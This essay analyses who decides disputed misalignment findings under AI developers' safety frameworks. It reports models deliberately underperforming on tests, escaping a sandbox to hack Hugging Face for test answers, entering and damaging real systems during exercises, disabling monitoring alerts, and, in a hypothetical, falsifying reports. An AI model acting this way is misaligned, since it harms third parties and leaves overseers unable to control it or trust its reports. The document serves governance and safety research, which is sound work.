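# Who Decides Disputed Misalignment Findings Under AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

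## Safety frameworks, triggers and disputed findings

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks, policies that set out how they assess severe risks from their own models and what they will do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose first version dates from September 2023, as voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on the company's duties under Californian and European law, credits METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with proposing such policies.

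Much of the content of these safety frameworks concerns what a model can do. Evidence of misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or use means that its developer did not intend, is harder to handle. Someone inside or outside the company may report that a model deceived its users or tampered with the controls on it, and the company may answer that the evidence does not count. Somebody has to settle that dispute, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework includes a separate procedure for doing so.

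### How an if-then commitment works

The basic device in a safety framework is the if-then commitment, which requires the developer to take certain steps, such as adding safeguards, reporting or pausing, if a model turns out to have a certain property. The "if" condition is the trigger.

OpenAI, for example, tracks three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background in the field, make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a web search could find then does not reach High. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have security controls in place that meet a stated standard, and must add safeguards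 against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI first uses automated tests to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed it. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. The committee considers the scores but is not bound by them, because OpenAI also allows "holistic judgment" about how sound the tests were. The committee therefore has some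 discretion even here, though the question it decides is fairly definite.

In 2026 a model set off a trigger of this kind in cybersecurity. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached Critical, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then required monitoring of every use of Astra with tools and held back many workloads until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September, reporting that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them, across a wide range of well-defended targets and without human guidance. Two days later OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

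### Why misalignment fits the form badly

Astra's classification was based on the model's capabilities rather than its inclinations, which are much harder to turn into a trigger.

A capability is easier to prove than a tendency. If a model writes a working exploit for a well-defended system, it has shown that it can, however hard testers pushed it. OpenAI runs its capability tests on versions of a model that rarely refuse, with the best supporting software it has, and treats the result as a lower bound. The same approach does not carry over to tendencies. One act of deception under one prompt does not show how often the model would deceive anyone in other situations, and even a hundred runs without deception do not show what it would do in a setting that nobody tested. Pushing the model harder does not help much, because it also makes it easier to argue that the testers caused the behaviour.

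A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic gives this as a reason it does not guarantee that it will always meet its own standard on misalignment, because AI systems may increasingly be able to ["detect and manipulate testing"]. OpenAI uses the word "sandbagging" for a model's ability and propensity to respond to an evaluation in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which falsely reassures the testers. It may also take the scenario for fiction and play the villain, producing a dramatic transcript that is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

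OpenAI's risk categories reflect the difficulty. A capability must meet five criteria to become one of the three tracked areas, including that OpenAI can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. OpenAI lists sandbagging and "undermining safeguards" (such as deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in a safeguard's code) separately, among areas that do not yet meet the criteria and need more research. These areas still affect what OpenAI requires, but mostly in combination with a model's tracked capabilities. If a model that is already High or Critical in a tracked area also proves able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI requires that the case for those safeguards hold up despite this.

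Misalignment appears directly in the main table only under cybersecurity, where a model that reaches High needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI may use it internally on a large scale. The concern is that such a model could break out of the monitoring on which everything else depends. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the attention to internal use but objected that reaching High in other categories does not trigger this requirement, and that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The first objection is right about the table, but elsewhere in the document OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards, for models that are High or Critical in any tracked area, as a potential response to models that can carry out long attacks without human direction. The second objection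 seems more serious, because OpenAI's standard for a well-aligned model is that it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, which leaves room for prolonged disagreement about what counts as sufficient.

### Findings, artifact readings and adjudicators

A finding is reported evidence that a particular model is misaligned. For example, a tester might place a model in a simulated company, give it access to the mail server and activity logs, and report that it deleted the record of its own mistakes. The developer might reply that the company was so plainly artificial that the model treated the exercise as a story. This is an artifact reading, the claim that a finding reflects the test set-up or role-play and not the model's real tendencies. An artifact reading may well be correct, but a developer can offer one against nearly any finding from a constructed test, and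 has a commercial interest in its being accepted.

The adjudicator is the person or body who decides whether a disputed finding counts as a trigger. If a framework has no separate procedure for such disputes, the adjudicator will usually be whoever signs off on the model's risk assessment. At both companies, that is initially senior management.

Developers as well as critics report findings. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment, and adds six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. Disclosing a case does not in itself oblige OpenAI to act on it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, if the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the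 safeguards suffice. The document sets no deadline for this and does not specify what happens to the model in the meantime.

OpenAI has a much stricter rule for live alerts. Under the monitoring system it described in August 2026, an automated flag for a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. This is an if-then commitment about conduct, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It works because the condition is narrow, covering a particular run and a particular boundary with a 30-minute limit. A finding about a model's general tendencies does not provide such a specific condition for a rule.

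### From crossing a line to judging an argument

Anthropic has largely abandoned fixed triggers. Its early policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a specific list of required controls. The company was already moving away from fixed triggers in October 2024, when it reduced one of them, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" for further study. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from the danger level. It kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

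Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and version 3.4 (8 July 2026) keeps its structure. Anthropic says it made the change because fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and because the overall danger depends on every developer, so a careful company that stopped alone might only let careless ones take the lead. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations take the form of a "strong argument" that a given risk is low.

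On misalignment, the argument falls due when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, to the point where serious sabotage is plausible. In the near term Anthropic has in mind chiefly models at work inside AI companies, where they could influence how the company trains their successors or what evidence it uses to judge their safety. The developer should then argue convincingly that its systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects some combination of four supports:

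- internal restrictions and code review that limit the opportunities for sabotage;
- tests showing that the models lack the ability to do it unnoticed;
- monitoring of, or limits on, what the models do inside the company;
- evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

A finding of misalignment bears on the last of these, and the developer can concede the finding and still rely on the other three. Besides calling the finding an artifact, a company can therefore set it aside by arguing that the behaviour is real but the model could not do much harm with it. OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument. To show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, OpenAI may rely on one or more of five claims for each route to harm, and only two of them concern the model's values or its obedience. The others are that the model cannot act autonomously, that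 oversight would catch it, and that the system gives it no means of doing damage.

Anthropic has not promised to deliver the "strong argument" on misalignment either. It plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee it.

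Anthropic's commitments to delay are narrower still and depend on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay as needed to match their safety. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the choice with the company. In April and again in July 2026, Anthropic revised how it defines the automation threshold for "highly capable" models, which it admits has proven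 difficult to put into practice.

OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's, has a clause about competitors. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must disclose it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. This clause is an exception to requirements that already apply, whereas Anthropic's firm commitments to delay begin only once certain facts about competitors hold.

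OpenAI is also moving towards arguments. In August 2026 it said that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, and doubts that safety cases for AI can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

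The adjudicator has to answer different questions under the two forms of framework. In the case of the model that deleted its logs, an adjudicator using a framework of levels first asks whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as High in cybersecurity. If it has not, the finding may oblige the developer to do very little, however alarming it looks. If it has, the framework requires certain safeguards, and the finding becomes evidence about whether they are good enough. Under a framework of arguments, once sabotage is in scope, no threshold has to be crossed first. The adjudicator has to ask whether the whole argument is still adequate given the finding, and two competent people can agree on every fact in the transcript and still answer differently.

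Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It writes that the best remedy is probably for third parties to determine which developers must make arguments about risk and which of those arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, ordinarily decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate.

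## What the parties to a dispute disagree about

A developer that rejects a finding may be rejecting any of several things. In the case of the model that deleted the record of its own mistakes, the company could deny that the deletion happened. It could accept the deletion and call it an artifact of the test. It could argue that its safety framework does not cover deleted logs, or point to monitoring it has added since and call that enough. Each reply answers a different question:

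1. What did the model do?
2. What does the behaviour show about the model?
3. Does the wording of the framework cover it?
4. Was the developer's response adequate?

Establishing what a model did requires complete logs and the skills of an incident investigator. Determining what the behaviour shows about the model requires experimental researchers, who can rerun the model under altered conditions. Someone used to reading contracts or statutes can judge better than investigators or researchers whether a framework's wording covers a case, and knowing how neural networks work helps very little with that question. Judging the response requires security engineers and someone with the authority to decide how much risk may remain.

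### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a model at that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of going ahead without these safeguards. The group argued that this broke SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

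OpenAI replied that it had never been obliged to apply those safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only where High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

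Both readings have some support in the framework. In its table of thresholds, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how an autonomous model could evade its monitoring. The safeguards column lists the misalignment requirement without that condition. However, the framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy, which has its own misalignment report, would be partly redundant if High cyber capability alone were enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted that it was unclear whether the requirement depended on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

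The critics' reading seems more natural, because someone who wants to know what OpenAI must do will look in the column that lists its obligations. But the text is ambiguous, and OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the document that accompanied the release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would have gone against OpenAI here. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before it released the model.

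Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough. OpenAI had no robust test or settled threshold for this, and relied on proxies, such as a public benchmark called TerminalBench, and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor, which OpenAI took as suggesting "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model reach new results after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

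OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. If OpenAI had applied the first standard in both cases, its own reading of the framework would probably have required the misalignment safeguards.

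It would also have fallen short of them, at least in part. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. Much therefore depended on how one phrase was interpreted, and no outside body ruled on it at the time. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating.

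A critic could also have started from the model's behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that in some cases it reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that it did not yet have evidence of a propensity to sabotage research or to copy itself out of the company. Both statements can be true, since underperforming on test questions is not the same as sabotage. Experiments would be needed to find out how well one behaviour predicts the other, and a close reading of the framework would not have helped.

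### The Hugging Face intrusion and the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment earlier that month. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that was not yet public. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

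Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Calvin's question. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with external advisers. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, would oversee the review.

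Neither side disputed the main facts, and treating the finding as an artifact would not have helped OpenAI, because the threshold concerns capability. The difficulty was the threshold's definition, which a model can meet in either of two ways. It can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

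Johnston conceded that the attack might not show exploits of every severity, since the threshold could require, for example, one that gives deep control of an operating system. The alternative about novel strategies has no such condition, so the critics' case looks stronger there. It still depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target and how original a chain of exploits must be to count as a novel strategy. OpenAI's framework doesn't define either term precisely enough to settle these questions.

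OpenAI next publicly classified Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. Its first warning, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was based on expert assessments and on evaluations from the preceding few days. OpenAI said Astra was the first model it was designating at that level, so it had not given GPT-5.6 Sol the same designation. Nolan had described the other model in the Hugging Face attack only as unreleased and more capable. Astra's designation shows that OpenAI was willing to use the Critical level, but it does not answer Calvin's question about the models that broke into Hugging Face.

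Johnston also objected to OpenAI's response, asking where the misalignment safeguards were. GPT-5.6 was at the High level in cybersecurity, and the models in the attack had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to meet the condition OpenAI had relied on in February. This objection is harder to dismiss than the argument over the Critical level, because it does not depend on how severe an exploit must be. But outsiders could not see which safeguards OpenAI had in place internally, so an adjudicator would have to find out.

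### How far Anthropic blamed the set-up, and how far its models

Anthropic largely disagreed with its own first account. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and on 30 July *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

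Even the bare facts took time to establish. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR, which is to investigate independently. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the incidents, and it soon had to correct that too, because one of the models had entered a single neighbouring system and not several. The assessment describes four models whose conduct differed a good deal:

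| Model | Outcome | What the model stated | What Anthropic found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security vendor's database | The internet it could reach was a simulation | It carried on despite extra signs that the systems were real, and stood down only at an unambiguous statement |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated third party's system | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point |
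| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account | The company was real but part of the exercise | A forceful instruction that prohibited access stopped it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's private information | The systems belonged to the exercise | It had tried to give up the task eight times |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. This explanation treated the behavior as an artifact, although the damage was real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It said the set-up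 had also contributed.

The September assessment shifted more of the blame to the models. Anthropic now concluded that their reasoning had leaned towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. It regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

The clearest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs that the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps. It could therefore read the evidence correctly but mostly failed to do so during the task. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with more signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm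 but continued about as often.

Anthropic still blames the set-up for much of what happened. It believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had kept the models off the internet as intended. None of the instructions told the models which systems were in scope. One exercise used a fictional company whose name nearly matched a real company's, and in two others the target became unreachable partway through, so the model could not finish its task. But Anthropic treats the configuration error as only the proximate cause. In its view, the error exposed a second failure, in the models, that its pre-release testing had missed.

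The company also accepts some blame for how it trained Mythos 5. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it had left out a set of training tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, partly because employees found the version trained without them much more usable. It now says leaving them out was a mistake that probably made the model worse.

A separate incident makes it harder to attribute everything to misconfiguration. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

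In the September assessment, Anthropic was judging its own product, and it relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The main conclusion goes against Anthropic's interest, which makes the findings against the tested models easier to accept than the reassurances. Anthropic offers two reassurances. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it reports that the models never pursued goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they had done. An outside investigator could usefully check those two claims first.

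The incidents also make artifact readings less convincing in general. Mythos 5 gave one in its own written reasoning, and one of Anthropic's automated monitors accepted it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about half of them once researchers removed the reasoning. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did this only when they had stated that their environment was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about the numbers. But believing that an environment is simulated is a poor defence for a model that can be wrong about it, and the systems that Mythos 5 attacked in the original incident were real.

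### A test case

These disputes are hard to use for comparing adjudicators because each mixes several questions and most of the facts came from the developer, so a hypothetical case is simpler. An outside laboratory tests a developer's model as an agent that maintains software for an invented company and reports to human overseers. In 12 of 100 runs, the model falsifies its reports, for example by claiming to have run checks it skipped. The laboratory reports this as a finding of misalignment. The developer replies that the model took the scenario for fiction, and declines to treat the finding as a trigger.

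The two sides can probably agree on what the model did if the laboratory shares its transcripts. With 12 falsified reports in 100 independent runs, the model's underlying rate in that test is probably between about 7% and 20%, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But nobody can infer from this how often the model would falsify reports in ordinary work.

Researchers can test the developer's reply. They should read the 88 honest runs as well as the 12 dishonest ones. If the model remarks on the artificial company just as often when it reports honestly, its belief that the scenario is fiction explains little of the dishonesty. The laboratory could then repeat the test with more realistic materials and with cruder ones. If the rate of dishonest reports falls towards zero as the scenario becomes more convincing, that would support the developer, though the developer would still have to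 show that the model does not mistake real work for fiction. If the rate stays level, that would be strong evidence against the view that the test's artificiality caused the dishonesty.

Whether the finding is a trigger depends on the developer's framework. Under a framework like OpenAI's, the adjudicator would need to know the model's capability level, while under one like Anthropic's, they would need to know how much the argument that sabotage is unlikely depends on the model's honesty.

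Finally, suppose the developer offers to check every report against the agent's logs automatically. Security engineers don't need to settle what the model believed to judge whether this check would catch the falsified reports. The two sides might agree on this remedy while still disagreeing about the finding. But the remedy covers only part of the problem if the developer also uses the model for work whose results logs can't confirm.

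### Six tests for an adjudicator

Several kinds of body could decide the case of the falsified reports, from a committee inside the company to a government institute. Six tests help to compare them:

- Access to evidence. The adjudicator should be able to read complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning, and to run the model again under altered conditions. The Midas Project had to argue from published documents, whereas Anthropic has promised METR transcripts and conversations with its staff.
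- Competence. What counts is skill in the question actually in dispute. A committee of machine-learning researchers may be excellent at testing an artifact reading and no better than anyone else at interpreting a badly drafted table.
- Independence. The adjudicator should not gain if the finding fails to count. It matters who appoints its members, who pays them and who can dismiss them.
- Power to bind. If the developer can listen to the ruling and carry on, the adjudicator is an adviser. Johnston and Calvin could embarrass OpenAI, but they could not oblige it to add a single safeguard.
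- Speed. The ruling has to come while it can still affect what the developer does with the model. The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex became public only after the release.
- Published reasons. Outsiders should be able to see which of the four questions the adjudicator answered, and on what evidence. OpenAI's statement in July told them neither.

Few bodies will do well on all six. The people with the fullest access usually work for the developer, and outsiders who are free to criticise the developer often depend on it for evidence. Speed can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic attributed its July account partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and the analysis that overturned that account took more than a month longer. An adjudicator who needs that much time should be able to order temporary restrictions, because otherwise the developer can keep using the model until the ruling.

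## Safety advisory groups, responsible scaling officers and chief executives

Today, a developer's own staff are the first and usually the only people to rule on a disputed finding. The chief executive makes the final decision at OpenAI, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make it together at Anthropic. The two companies differ mainly in who prepares the decision and how many people see the documents.

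### A finding's route through OpenAI

Before a release, OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report containing the automated test results and anything that should affect their interpretation. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. A finding of misalignment would normally reach the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) through one of these reports. OpenAI's framework has no procedure for an outsider to submit a finding to the SAG, so an employee has to decide to include it in a report.

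The SAG then assesses the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI wants the group's demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group can choose whether to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and also appoints its chair. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the framework does not mention a vote. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 report in the newsletter Obsolete, identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. OpenAI did not name the other members in the framework, which it published the same day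 as the report.

OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and decides how much remaining risk to take. It can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice. A board committee can review leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

Findings that arrive at other times can reach the SAG by two other routes. If OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety changes in a way that calls for an urgent response, the company can ask the SAG to fast-track a report. The SAG also receives periodic reviews of research on topics such as sandbagging, and considers whether the evidence justifies changing company practice or the framework itself. A finding could therefore change OpenAI's rules for later models even if it led to no action on the model that produced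 it. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

### A finding's route through Anthropic

At Anthropic the main document is the Risk Report. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval they need only in special cases.

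Unusually, one employee, the RSO, proposes changes to the policy, makes judgement calls on its meaning, approves development and deployment decisions under it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. If Anthropic had a dispute like OpenAI's over the words "in conjunction with", the same person could have proposed the wording, interpreted it and handled any complaint about that interpretation.

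Public analysis of a finding about a model already on the market may also have to wait until the next Risk Report. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater misalignment risks than any it has publicly analysed. The company makes both determinations itself, and a new finding about a model it has already analysed does not clearly require another report.

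### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind spreads the decision over several committees. Under its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability. Internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council then review and approve the plan. Once a model has reached a dangerous capability level, one of these bodies must also find the safety case adequate before general release.

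On paper, the councils have more power than the SAG because they approve plans, while the SAG only advises. But Google did not list the councils' members in the document or explain which council prevails if two disagree, so an outsider with a finding would not know which one to contact.

### What employees can do if they disagree

Anthropic has a standing Alignment Stress-Testing team that looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. In 2025 the team reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Anthropic published the review alongside the report. Under the present policy, internal comments on a Risk Report go to the decision-makers and then to the board and the trust, so the chief executive cannot easily keep a serious objection from either body. Anthropic has not committed to publishing such comments every time.

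Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect them from retaliation and update the board on the reports every quarter. Employees can choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO, one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic (2026) added more channels in February, along with a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

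This channel is poorly suited to disputed findings because it deals with noncompliance. Suppose an Anthropic researcher believes that the chief executive and the RSO accepted a weak argument that a finding was an artifact. The policy lets them make that judgement, so a bad judgement made by the proper procedure may not breach it. OpenAI's wording is a little broader, since employees can raise concerns about how the company implements its framework as well as about violations. OpenAI also keeps an internal record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore discover that leadership had overruled the SAG, which would be hard for an outsider.

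How well these rights work in practice is uncertain. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is one person's account, and it predates the current framework or overlaps with its first days. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. It says it made the change because some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

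### The case for insiders

The argument for letting insiders decide is that they have the evidence, know how to interpret it and can act on it quickly.

Company insiders clearly have better access to evidence than outsiders. Anthropic had left a set of tasks out of Mythos 5's training, which turned out to be part of the explanation for the model's conduct, and an outsider would have had little reason to ask about it. But having the records does not ensure that anybody reads them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days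 later.

No court has tested these allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

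Models can also damage the evidence. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Anthropic's policy recommends that once models can automate AI research, developers carefully analyse whether an AI system has manipulated much of the key evidence. If logs are compromised, insiders who rely on them have little advantage over outsiders who read copies.

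The people who trained a model have expertise that helps with some questions. They are well placed to know which changes to a test would separate a real tendency from an artifact, and they may know where to find earlier versions of the model for comparison and how its training rewarded honesty. Their expertise helps less when the dispute is about the wording of the framework, as it was with GPT-5.3-Codex. Outside researchers can also run many of the same experiments if the developer gives them the model and enough computing time.

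Insiders' speed is the hardest advantage for anyone else to match. In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology site's summary of the announcement. After an escape in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. When it held back workloads in August, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people would be unable to proceed until the new requirements were met.

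Speed is a strong reason to let insiders halt a model, since an outside body could hardly act in 35 seconds. It is a much weaker reason to let them dismiss a finding, because the company can stop the model first and let someone else decide later whether it may restart.

### The case against insiders

Critics object first that insiders judge their own product. The people who rule on a finding have often spent months on the model, and upholding the finding may delay the launch. A defender can reply that executives have reason to be cautious because the company also suffers if it is wrong, as OpenAI found when its models attacked Hugging Face and California sued. But the company gets the benefits of a release immediately, while much of the harm from a misaligned model would come later and fall on other people. An executive who weighs only the company's interests would therefore accept more risk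 than the public would want.

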